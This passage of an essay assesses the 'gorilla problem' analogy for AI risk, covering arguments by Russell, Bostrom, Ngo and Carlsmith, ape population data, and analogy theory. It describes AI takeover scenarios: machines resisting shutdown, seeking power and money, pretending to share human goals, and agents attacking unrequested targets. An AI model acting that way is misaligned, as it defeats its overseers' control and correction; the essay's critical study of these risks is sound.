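This sympathy can weaken the image as a warning. People who feel it also pay for reserves and rangers, so a reader may reasonably hope that a superintelligence would look after humans in the same way. Bartlett uses a gentler example in the interview. He tells Russell that if his French bulldog, Pablo, were the more intelligent of the two, "I'd be on the leash." A pet dog is safe and well fed, but somebody else decides when it goes out, so the example clearly illustrates the loss of autonomy but hardly conveys the threat to survival.

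Gorillas and chimpanzees share most of these advantages, and authors sometimes seem to swap them without much thought. But gorillas are larger and look more melancholy, so they better suit a passage about a species whose future is out of its control. Chimpanzees are better for an argument about minds, and it is easier to picture one plotting against humanity. In chapter 6, Russell uses them to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell calls "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because humans allow it. The example shows that one species can dominate another without beating it at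 everything, and it would work less well with gorillas, which are known mainly for their strength.

### What the author can postpone

An author who begins with apes doesn't have to say when the machines will arrive. Bostrom states in the preface that his argument does not depend on a big breakthrough being close, though he thinks superintelligence is somewhat likely to arrive this century. Russell quotes this disclaimer in chapter 6 and adds an example. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know in advance how long a solution would take.

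The image also lets a writer warn of extinction without explaining how it would happen. Gorillas do not understand rifles or land titles, and their ignorance has not protected them. Russell relies on this when he explains why he can't describe exactly how people would die. He says in The Diary Of A CEO that gorillas or dodos would not have had the faintest idea how they were going to go extinct: "Humans do something and then we're all dead." People can only imagine methods they already know, such as an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war. He then speculates that a superintelligence with far greater control over physics might divert the sun's energy and turn the Earth into a snowball within days. The weaker party may indeed not see the method coming, but a sceptic could fairly answer that failing to imagine a method is no evidence that there is one.

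The machine does not have to be hostile or conscious, either. Most people wish gorillas no harm, yet gorillas are still in trouble. Russell says that gorillas are not thinking everything would have been fine if humans hadn't been conscious. What matters to them is what humans do. When his phone beats him at chess, he doesn't think it won because it is conscious; it is better than he is "in that little world".

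A reader can accept everything about the apes and still ask how anyone would build such a machine, how it would gain power, why it would use that power against people, and why its makers couldn't correct it. *Superintelligence* takes up these questions later, in roughly that order. Chapter 2 covers the possible routes to superintelligence, chapters 4 to 6 how fast it could develop and how it could take over, chapter 7 its motives, and chapter 9 the methods of control. In the interview with Fitch, Bostrom said that people could think superintelligent machines might be powerful and risky without knowing where to go from there. He wanted readers to finish the book able to see specific research projects they could pursue.

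In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues only that AI will at some point become smarter than humans if technology keeps advancing, and that people should perhaps worry about this. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blogger's assessment of the book, observes that he does not assume a very fast takeoff or swarms of nanobots. The reviewer admires how the book makes the risk "not sound weird", and credits this to Russell's habit of starting from present-day systems such as social media. The gorillas may help too, since they are familiar animals, but the review does not mention them.

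### What Russell's chapter does next

After naming the gorilla problem, Russell cites earlier thinkers who felt the same unease. In 1847 Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, worried that calculating machines might one day find a way to remedy their own defects and produce ideas beyond human understanding. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has banned all machinery after a civil war over whether to keep it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he considered turning off the power "at strategic moments". These examples show that intelligent people have long had this worry, but not what to do about it. Russell describes the fears behind these drastic responses as "inchoate".

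He then considers a ban on the research and rejects it. If a ban is the only way to solve the gorilla problem, he writes, "it isn't going to be solved". He still has to work out why making better AI might be a bad thing, and the gorilla comparison doesn't help with that. The gorillas' ancestors didn't design humans, so their story contains no design mistake that an engineer could avoid.

Russell finds the mistake in the objectives that people give to machines. He introduces the problem with King Midas, then illustrates it with two requests that sound harmless. In the first, somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it induces tumours in every living person so that it can test millions of compounds at once. In the second, somebody asks a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and the chemical reaction it sets off uses up a quarter of the oxygen in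 the atmosphere. Neither machine acts out of malice, and Russell doesn't expect people to build machines for the purpose of taking over the world. He thinks the purpose is more likely to be profit, or higher scores on surveys of user happiness.

Russell next describes a machine that stops people from switching it off so that it can fetch the coffee, and then machines that pursue money and computing power because these are useful for almost any goal. He discusses the intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design and becomes far more intelligent than people, only near the end of the chapter. He treats it as possible but not certain, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Within about ten pages, he has given the reader a mechanism and a motive that the gorilla comparison lacks.

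The chapter ends with four possible responses: retreat from AI research, denial of the risk, mitigation through better design, and resignation. Russell thinks resignation is the worst. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined "unhuman superminds" with affairs as far beyond human concerns as ours are beyond those of bacteria, and objects that a future without conscious beings would contain nothing of value. He has already dismissed retreat, so denial and mitigation take up the rest of the book. He returns briefly to the gorillas in the chapter on denial, where he wonders why some AI researchers insist that human-level AI is impossible and suspects that one reason is that its impossibility would get rid of the gorilla problem.

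## What has happened to gorillas and chimpanzees

Neither Bostrom nor Russell gives figures when discussing gorillas, presumably because most readers know that the animals are threatened. Three of the four kinds of gorilla are declining, but the fourth has been increasing since the 1980s. The causes of the decline are also more varied than Tallinn suggests when he describes cities replacing forests.

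Gorillas split from the common line of humans and chimpanzees about 8.5 to 12 million years ago, so modern gorillas are cousins of humans, not their ancestors. Russell's statement that the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans is literally true, but those animals were just as much the ancestors of humans. His date of ten million years ago fits the range, while the seven million in his textbook is a little too recent.

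### How many are left

Biologists recognise two species of gorilla, western and eastern, each with two subspecies. Nearly all living gorillas are western lowland gorillas. They live in dense forest across six countries and can't be counted one by one, so Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018), in *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, estimated their number from the nests they build to sleep in. The researchers combined surveys from 59 sites, which had taken 61,000 person-days of fieldwork, and predicted how many gorillas lived in the unsurveyed forest between them. Their total was well above earlier figures, which had left that forest out. They also found that the population had shrunk by 19.4% between 2005 and 2013. Three of the researchers projected the decline forward to 2020 in Gorilla Journal's *New Population Estimate for Western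 Lowland Gorillas*.

The IUCN APES Portal gives a 2016 estimate for the rarer Cross River gorilla. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) summarises the newest assessment of eastern gorillas, to which more than 60 experts contributed. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025) gives a total for chimpanzees.

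The status column uses the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which ranks species by their risk of extinction. *Endangered* means a very high risk and *Critically Endangered* an extremely high one.

| Ape | Latest estimate | Trend | Red List status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 361,919 in 2013; about 300,000 projected for 2020 | Down 2.7% a year | Critically Endangered since 2008 | Strindberg and colleagues; Gorilla Journal |
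| Cross River gorilla | 250–300 in 2016 | Down | Critically Endangered since 1996 | IUCN APES Portal |
| Grauer's gorilla (eastern) | Fewer than 7,000 in 2026 | Down about 60% in 20 years | Critically Endangered since 2016 | Senckenberg |
| Mountain gorilla (eastern) | 1,063, from counts in 2015–16 and 2018 | Up | Endangered since 2018 | Senckenberg for the trend |
| Chimpanzee (four subspecies) | Fewer than 460,000 in 2025 | Down from 1–2 million historically | Endangered; western subspecies Critically Endangered | Wessling and colleagues |

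The 300,000 western lowland gorillas are in a worse Red List category than the roughly one thousand mountain gorillas because the list measures extinction risk rather than rarity. The IUCN Red List (2016) assumed a loss of 2.56% a year for western gorillas, which compounds to more than 80% in 66 years, or three gorilla generations. Khatchadourian's phrase "at the edge of annihilation" suits the Cross River gorilla much better than the western lowland gorilla, which is not yet that close to extinction.

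The estimated number of Grauer's gorillas rose because surveys improved, while the population was still falling. In 2016 the IUCN reported a fall from 16,900 in 1994 to 3,800 in 2015. Today's figure is just under 7,000. Later surveys found more animals, largely outside the national parks, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *Community-led Conservation Promises Potential Hope for Great Apes in DRC*.

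Chimpanzee population trends also vary by subspecies. Strindberg's team found no statistically significant change in the number of central chimpanzees between 2005 and 2013. According to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, western chimpanzees declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800. They have vanished from three of the eleven countries where they used to live.

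There are more than eight billion people, or over 25,000 for each gorilla and about 18,000 for each chimpanzee. Strindberg and colleagues put the human population of the part of Africa where western lowland gorillas live at around 43 million, growing by 2.7% a year. The gorilla population there was shrinking at the same rate.

### Why most of them are declining

Hunting is the most widespread threat at the 70 gorilla sites covered by Gorilla Journal's *The APES Atlas*, ahead of logging, agriculture and mining. Hunters kill apes deliberately, mostly for meat to eat or sell, although this is illegal wherever great apes live. Apes are not usually their main target, according to Gorilla Journal's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018*, but hunters supplying mining and logging camps kill them along with other animals. The law does little to stop this. Between 2005 and 2011, the authorities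 made only 27 arrests for trading in great apes, and a quarter of those never led to a prosecution.

A gorilla's strength is useless against a gun and may make things worse. Strindberg and colleagues explain that gorillas live in stable groups of about ten, and the adult male puts himself in danger by defending the females and young. If a poacher kills him, the group may break up, and an unrelated male may then kill the infants. Chimpanzees in heavily hunted areas rarely confront people, and they can scatter quickly because they move in small parties. Local taboos on eating apes also protect chimpanzees more than gorillas, because more people refuse to eat an animal that looks so much like a human. The researchers' model predicted 88% more chimpanzee nests on a stretch of the Gabonese coast with such a taboo than in a similar, little-disturbed part of Congo without one.

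Apes lose forest as a side effect of loggers wanting timber and farmers wanting fields, whatever those people think of apes. Tallinn and Price had this cause in mind, but clearing was not the main problem for western lowland gorillas in the years Strindberg's team studied. Deforestation in Central Africa had been low by the standards of tropical Africa, though it was rising, and companies had been allocated less than 1% of the apes' range for oil palm. Gorillas also like the herbs that grow beside logging roads.

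The roads do harm by letting hunters in. Where there were no guards, the model predicted 55% more gorilla nests 25 kilometres from a road than half a kilometre from one. An unguarded place 25 kilometres from a road had 52% fewer nests than a guarded place beside a road. Some of that gap may exist because governments and companies post guards where gorillas are already plentiful, but the gap would be hard to explain if the road itself were the main danger.

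Chimpanzees suffer more from the logging itself. They depend on fruiting trees and defend fixed territories, so when loggers displace a community, it may end up in lethal fights with its neighbours. Wessling and colleagues report that the chimpanzees' range has shrunk by as much as 70% in some countries, including Côte d'Ivoire.

Disease is the cause of decline least under human control. Ebola killed thousands of apes in Gabon and Congo in the 1990s and early 2000s, and 90 to 95% of the apes died in the worst outbreaks. People did not infect them deliberately and cannot yet prevent the disease in wild apes. Strindberg and colleagues predicted 75% fewer gorilla nests in affected areas, which cover about 8% of the subspecies' range. Even without poaching, a population could take 75 to 131 years to recover fully, and it may never recover if poaching continues.

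Other infections come directly from people. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), Joward Baluku, a Ugandan wildlife official, counts human disease among the biggest threats to mountain gorillas. Visitors could infect the gorillas, but they also help pay to protect them.

Armed conflict makes several of these dangers worse. In Gorilla Journal's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species*, the primatologist Liz Williamson describes how soldiers and militias in the wars in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo made guns easier to get and took part in illegal mining. Hunters killed thousands of Grauer's gorillas to feed the miners. The fighters wanted territory and minerals, so the war harmed gorillas incidentally, although the hunters shot them deliberately. Hunger is a less likely explanation for the massacre of at least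 ten mountain gorillas in 2007, because hunters do not target mountain gorillas for meat. Suspicion fell on people in the illegal charcoal trade, whom the park's rangers had been obstructing.

### The mountain gorilla's recovery

In the 1980s, fewer than 620 mountain gorillas were left. They live in the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda, and in Uganda's Bwindi forest and a small adjoining reserve. Bittel (2018) reported that the Virunga population grew from 480 in 2010 to 604 in June 2016. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* reports that the population around Bwindi rose from 400 in 2011 to at least 459 in 2018. The 2016 and 2018 counts add up to at least 1,063.

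These counts are not exact. The Conversation gives 458 instead of 480 for the Virungas in 2010, and at the time of writing the Bwindi results had not been peer reviewed. But 418 of the 604 Virunga gorillas belonged to groups used to people, so staff could follow them daily and count them easily. The increase is very unlikely to be a counting error.

Survey teams began counting the Bwindi gorillas again in 2025, and the International Gorilla Conservation Programme (2025) promised results in 2026. Baluku told Xinhua at the end of September 2026 that preliminary data showed the population had grown, but the final count was still to come.

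The IUCN moved the mountain gorilla from Critically Endangered to Endangered in November 2018. Its specialists had reconsidered the status a decade earlier but decided to wait, because militias were poaching heavily in Virunga National Park and rebels held one sector for more than a year after government rangers had to leave. By 2018 the Virunga population was well above 250 mature animals, the limit for Critically Endangered, and Fortune (2018) reported that the IUCN credited anti-poaching patrols and veterinary care. The eastern gorilla as a species stayed Critically Endangered because of losses among Grauer's gorillas, its other subspecies.

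Protection involved far more than declaring a park. Rangers patrol for poachers and remove snares, and vets treat wounds and respiratory infections. The three countries cooperate across their borders, and villages near the parks receive a share of the money from gorilla tourism. In 2011 Martha Robbins and colleagues compared Virunga gorillas that were used to people with those that were not. Ordinary law enforcement protected both groups, but staff also watched over the first group every day, and vets could treat them. The first group grew by about 4% a year, while the second declined by about 0.7%. Conventional protection had slowed the losses, but numbers grew only among the gorillas that also received something closer to individual care.

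This work is expensive because every group that is used to people needs its own team every day, indefinitely. Williamson, quoted by Senckenberg, says it will need more long-term funding. Conservation has also harmed some people. Uganda evicted the Batwa, a forest people, when it made Bwindi a national park in 1991, and more than 200 rangers have died in the line of duty in Virunga National Park.

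### How the image holds up

The record strongly supports the claim that the apes' fate depends on humans, and the recovery is better evidence for it than the decline. A population might shrink because of bad luck or disease. In the Virungas, gorilla numbers began to rise after people changed what they did, although the gorillas were no cleverer or stronger than before. The 2026 assessment predicts that the gains will reverse quickly if protection stops. Ebola is a partial exception, but it doesn't contradict Bostrom, who claimed only that the gorillas' fate depends more on humans than on gorillas.

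Gorillas as a whole have clearly fared badly. Mountain gorillas have done well over the past forty years, but they are only about one in 300 of the gorillas alive. They are also still far from a full recovery, with a score of 25% in the assessment, where 100% would mean viable populations playing their full ecological role throughout the range they had around 1800. Most of the Virunga gorillas live under daily human supervision. Mountain gorillas are safer than they were but no less dependent on humans, so their recovery shows that dependence need not end in extinction, which matters for what the comparison can prove about AI.

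Tallinn and Price were right that none of this required hatred, but their explanation leaves out hunters, who kill gorillas on purpose. A man who shoots a gorilla for meat need not dislike gorillas. Only some of the losses were accidental, even though most involved no malice.

Human affection for apes did not prevent the losses either. Neither did the law, because more than half of western lowland gorillas live where no guards enforce it. Humans, the dominant species, have never had a single policy towards apes. Poachers set snares and rangers remove them, and what happens to a particular gorilla depends largely on who gets there first.

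## The argument the image carries

The fate of gorillas and chimpanzees depends on humans. To argue from this fact to a risk from machines, a writer has to explain why humans have this power and claim that machines could acquire it for the same reason. Talks and prefaces that use the ape image often leave the audience to supply those steps. AI Impacts, Richard Ngo and Joe Carlsmith have written them out, making it easier to see which ones the ape example supports.

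### The premises

In AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from August 2024, Katja Grace and two co-authors set out the reasoning in numbered steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, primarily because of superior cognitive abilities.
   - When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it.
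   - They get it because of this cognitive advantage.
2. Therefore, the arrival of any "species" cleverer than humans will end human control of the future and destroy most of the future's value.
3. AI will become the cleverest "species", a position that humans hold now.

Steps 2 and 3 imply that humans will lose control and that the future will lose most of its value. The weak point is in step 2, because step 1 doesn't support everything that comes after "therefore".

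Step 1 describes what happens when a single species, humans, wants the same land as other animals. Step 2 covers any species cleverer than humans and drops the condition that both sides want the same thing. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, restores that condition in a remark quoted by AI Impacts, where he says that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, since only one can be. Nobody can tell from the history of apes whether an AI would want to be dominant.

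The argument's biggest leap is from who controls the future to how good that future is. Step 1 doesn't cover what makes a future good or bad, and humans could lose control to machines that managed the future well. The conclusion needs an extra premise, that the machines would pursue goals that leave little room for what humans value.

Grace and Young's catalogue contains such a premise, but in a different argument. Their second species argument stops at the claim that AI will dominate humans. Under a separate heading, "competent non-aligned agents", they reason that humans will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, that humans won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve them. The future would then go badly for humans. Grace and Young don't mention other species in this argument.

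### Ngo's and Carlsmith's versions

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* mentions the machines' goals from the start. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Ngo writes that humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He argues that AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks that maintain this control. If the AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

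The "if" and the "might" make this more modest than AI Impacts' version. Ngo still thought that it relied on vague concepts, so he broke it into four claims. He argues that there is a significant chance of all four coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
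3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo says how confident he is in each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and next most confident that misaligned AIs would gain control. He is less sure that the AIs' goals would be misaligned, and least sure that they would be agents with large-scale goals. The ape image mainly supports the claim about control, of which he was already fairly confident, and does little to support the claims he doubted most.

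He also points out that intelligence alone did not put humans in charge. They had a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well, and he thinks they would have got nowhere without it. Engineers might build a very intelligent machine without that drive. Ngo concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too heavily on treating machines like people.

Carlsmith has written both a much shorter version of the argument and a much longer one. The shorter one, in the 2024 essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, has a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. His conclusion is "That's scary." He immediately adds that this is "very far from airtight logic", but he likes the intuition pump and often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. If there is time, he may add that people couldn't stop superintelligent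 AIs whose goals conflicted with human interests. The premise already includes "more powerful than humans", so it assumes the step from intelligence to power that the gorilla comparison is supposed to support.

His long version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021, soon moves on from the apes. Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", though he thinks the broader worry behind it justifies extreme caution about creating agents much more intelligent than people. He explains the danger by arguing, much as Russell does, that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable agent would have a reason to seek it. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, he notes, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to stop it.

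Carlsmith then lists six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
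3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

He put a rough probability on each of the six premises and arrived at about 5% for all of them together, then raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. None of the premises refers to another species.

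### Caution, dependence and a bad outcome

A listener who hears that humans could end up like gorillas might conclude that people should be careful about building machines more intelligent than themselves, that the human future would depend on those machines, or that this future would be bad. Each of these claims needs more support than the one before it.

The argument for caution needs the fewest assumptions. A reader only has to accept that superior cognitive ability might bring control, and that the builders might fail to prevent this. Ngo borrows an example from Russell in which a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth in the next century. People could doubt both that the message was genuine and that the aliens were hostile, and still want to start preparing. A reader who accepts the example could favour anything from more testing to a ban. Ngo warns against claiming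 that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%. He thinks that if the chance were that low, researchers would probably have to clear up some basic confusions before they could start making AI safer.

A reader who concludes that humans would depend on the machines must also believe that the machines would get control. People might hand it over. Under the heading "loss of control via inferiority", Grace and Young describe AI systems becoming so much better at making decisions that people leave most decisions to them. They also give the counterargument that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far superior to them. For example, a driver who lets a navigation app choose every turn still chooses the destination.

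The machines might also take control from people who resisted. The gorilla comparison makes this resistance easy to overlook, because gorillas have never organised against humans. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the objection that people could intervene at several checkpoints, the last being to notice a threatening superintelligence and turn it off. The paper replies that such a system could earn money on financial markets without waiting for anyone to give it resources. It answers the point about the off switch much as Bostrom's TED talk does, by arguing that people would depend on the system and that it would be ready for an attempt to turn it off. This is a reasonable answer if the system already exists, is superintelligent and has a reason to stay on. It doesn't apply to earlier checkpoints, such as deciding not to train the system or not to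 connect it to the grid, and apes never had choices like these.

A bad outcome also requires that the machines' goals lead them to use their control in ways that harm people, and that nobody can correct them in time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of recorded debates about AI risk, sorts the speakers' reasoning into chains. In 14 chains, from 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, and the reasoning depends on the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans. In six chains, from four speakers, a gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable. The gorilla image belongs with this smaller group. Those six chains end with humanity exposed to manipulation and abuse, which does not mean that either would occur.

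The claim about most possible goals is also weaker than it sounds, because developers don't choose goals at random. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace argues that a system trained to have human-like goals may end up with goals close to human ones. She compares this with software that learned to generate pictures of faces and almost never leaves out the nose. She accepts that the comparison would fail if training accidentally produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share human goals.

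Even a conflict of goals need not end in extinction. Grace and Young note that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. The recovery of the mountain gorilla shows that a dependent population can grow. The colonial example is only mildly reassuring, because colonised peoples were as intelligent as their colonisers and, unlike gorillas, could learn to use the same weapons and institutions.

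### Testing the analogy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy starts from known similarities between a source and a target, and concludes that the target probably shares a further feature of the source. Similarities alone do not justify this conclusion. The relations "has the same colour as" and "is the same length as" obey the same logical rules, but nobody should infer that lines of equal length come in groups because white swans do.

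The swan argument fails because nothing connects the shared feature with the one to be inferred. The philosopher Mary Hesse required this connection to be causal. Paul Bartha, who developed a later theory of analogy, asks for a clear connection within the source and a reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, without any critical difference between the two. Setting out the gorilla comparison in two columns, as Hesse did with her examples, shows what it depends on:

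| Source: humans and apes | Target: AI and humans | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have greater cognitive ability than apes | AI would have greater cognitive ability than humans | Similar, if people build such AI |
| Humans control what happens to apes | AI would control what happens to humans | The point to be inferred |
| Humans have a strong drive to survive | AI may or may not have one | Unknown |
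| Apes did not design humans | Humans design AI | Different |

According to the encyclopedia, Hesse's causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, but his argument was still good. The gorilla comparison relies on only one similarity, greater cognitive ability, so it works only if that ability is what gives humans control over apes.

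Critics usually object that culture and coordination explain human power, that humans design AI, or that more intelligent species are not always more dominant. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them. Klotz (2026) adds in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years. But he accepts that humans are ecologically dominant, which is all the comparison with gorillas requires.

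Carlsmith's example of the mice shows that greater intelligence does not always bring control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. Grace thinks that humans became powerful largely by sharing and accumulating discoveries. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can get drinks from overseas. Carlsmith similarly says in a footnote that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The recent losses of gorillas fit this account, since they are due in large part to guns and logging roads, which no individual human invented alone.

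Cognitive ability is still part of the explanation, even if culture matters too. Vinding reports that individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and are highly cooperative. Chimpanzees lack much of this capacity and have never built up technology from generation to generation. Humans probably control the fate of apes because human minds made it possible to pool knowledge and act together, which is a more specific explanation than "humans are smarter".

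On the revised explanation, a single machine somewhat cleverer than the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann would be no match for a whole society. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years even with von Neumann's help. But her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, in which case the objection from culture may make little difference to the outcome. Many AI systems working together would pose a much more serious challenge than one such machine. They would still face people with their own AI tools, and their power would depend partly on whether people gave them legal rights and positions of influence and let them keep the money they earned.

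Vinding doubts that a leap like the one humans made can happen again. Humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both, and he argues that a more intelligent machine could only improve on these. He illustrates how little room might remain with chess ratings, which start at about 300 for a beginner. The highest human rating was 2,882, and estimates put the best possible player at around 3,600. But by his own figures, a player 700 points behind wins only about 1.5% of the time, so a fairly small gap at the top can still mean almost certain defeat.

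He is more convincing when he argues that people could understand such machines far better than chimpanzees understand people. Human knowledge of physics, economics and game theory would apply to machines too. But understanding an opponent doesn't guarantee beating it, since a programmer can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose to it every time.

The remaining difference is that humans design AI. On Hesse's account, an analogy fails once someone shows that an essential feature of the source is missing from the target. Physicists had long compared heat flow to fluid flow, but by her rule the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Nobody has shown that designing AI will let people keep control of it, so by the same rule this difference does not rule out the gorilla comparison.

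Carlsmith uses a different story about apes to explain how designers might lose control of what they create. Scientists engineer chimpanzees that are more intelligent than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and plan winning election campaigns. People who refuse their help lose to people who accept it, so the chimpanzees keep gaining influence outside the laboratory until some of them get the chance to seize power. The story is imaginary and is not evidence that this would happen with AI, but it shows why designing a creature does not guarantee control over it. It also corrects the original image, in which the weaker species did not design the stronger one.

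The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between using an analogy to make a conclusion probable and to show that an idea deserves investigation. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures because they resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun and turning on an axis. Those similarities justified looking for life there but were weak evidence that it existed. The gorilla comparison is likewise a good reason to investigate whether people could lose control of AI, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

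### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much of the argument the apes can support. The following probabilities are purely illustrative, not estimates, and each assumes that the previous event has happened:

- AI surpasses humans in cognitive ability: 0.9
- This brings AI control over humanity's future: 0.6
- Its goals conflict with human goals: 0.4

The chance that humans come to depend on AI is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The chance that they do so and the AI's goals conflict with theirs is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.22. Someone with these beliefs would think dependence slightly more likely than not, but would still expect to avoid the bad outcome.

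The gorilla image bears only on the 0.6, the chance that superior ability brings control. What happened to gorillas is not evidence about whether engineers will build such an AI or what it will want. If the image persuaded this person to raise 0.6 to 0.8, the final figure would rise from about 0.22 to 0.29. Even raising it to 1 would bring the final figure only to 0.36. But evidence that halved the chance of conflicting goals would cut the original figure to 0.11. A person whose estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.8 after hearing about gorillas would have let the image change the other numbers too, without evidence for doing so.

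*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a more detailed formula of the same kind. P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or lasting disempowerment, and the paper calculates it as p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and p₄ the chance that a well-aligned AI is not *corrigible*, where a corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it. With the same invented numbers and 0.1 for p₄, the result is about 0.25. In the paper, a takeover leads to a future of abundance if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible.

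Both calculations are only as reliable as the numbers that go into them. Carlsmith warns that his figures are subjective probabilities for imprecise claims in an argument with several steps. Dividing a prediction into more steps can make the final probability look small just because there are more fractions to multiply, especially if the calculation leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

### Brock's objection

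On 28 September 2026, the essayist Mike Brock objected to podcasts in which a guest predicts what superintelligence will do before anyone has established what "intelligence" means. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) quotes Bostrom's 2015 interview with NPR as an example of the comparison. Brock accepts that the gorilla gives listeners "a picture of helplessness", but says it doesn't establish which capacities would put humans in that position. To do that, somebody has to identify what a machine can do and explain how that would give it power over people who might oppose it.

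Brock thinks the word "smarter" covers several separate claims. Speakers go from saying that a machine is better at a task to saying that it is generally smarter, and then that it can pursue a future of its own choosing. He points out that even serious definitions of intelligence describe different things. François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom defines it roughly as the ability to find means to an end. A system could do very well on familiar tasks and still be slow to learn unfamiliar ones.

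A defender of the image can reply that an intuition pump only has to shift the burden of proof. Many people assume that humans will stay in charge because they always have. The gorilla comparison gives them a reason to doubt this, so anyone who says there is nothing to worry about has to explain why greater ability would not bring control in this case. Ngo similarly distinguishes how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. Darwin used an analogy for much the same purpose. He wrote in 1860 that the breeding of domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he then tested whether it explained a large number of facts.

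Brock's objection holds against anyone who offers the gorilla as proof that humans would lose control, and even more clearly against anyone who offers it as proof that the outcome would be bad. It weakens the case for AI risk as a whole much less. Carlsmith's argument may be mistaken, but it does not rely on an undefined idea of being smarter. In 2021 he had already named the relevant abilities, including research, strategy, engineering and persuasion, and explained why a system with those abilities might seek power.

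Brock is less persuasive when he adds that a machine's resistance to interruption does not prove that the machine fears death. Russell's coffee-fetching machine would resist without fear, and Brock accepts that software connected to important systems can do damage.

The reply about the burden of proof justifies caution, but not much more. A prediction of catastrophe also needs evidence. If developers showed convincingly that a system could not gain control, or that people could reliably correct it, repeating the gorilla comparison would not answer them. Better evidence has to come from AI systems themselves. At OpenAI, AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, which is better evidence about whether AI systems will pursue unintended goals than the history of gorillas is.

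## How audiences respond

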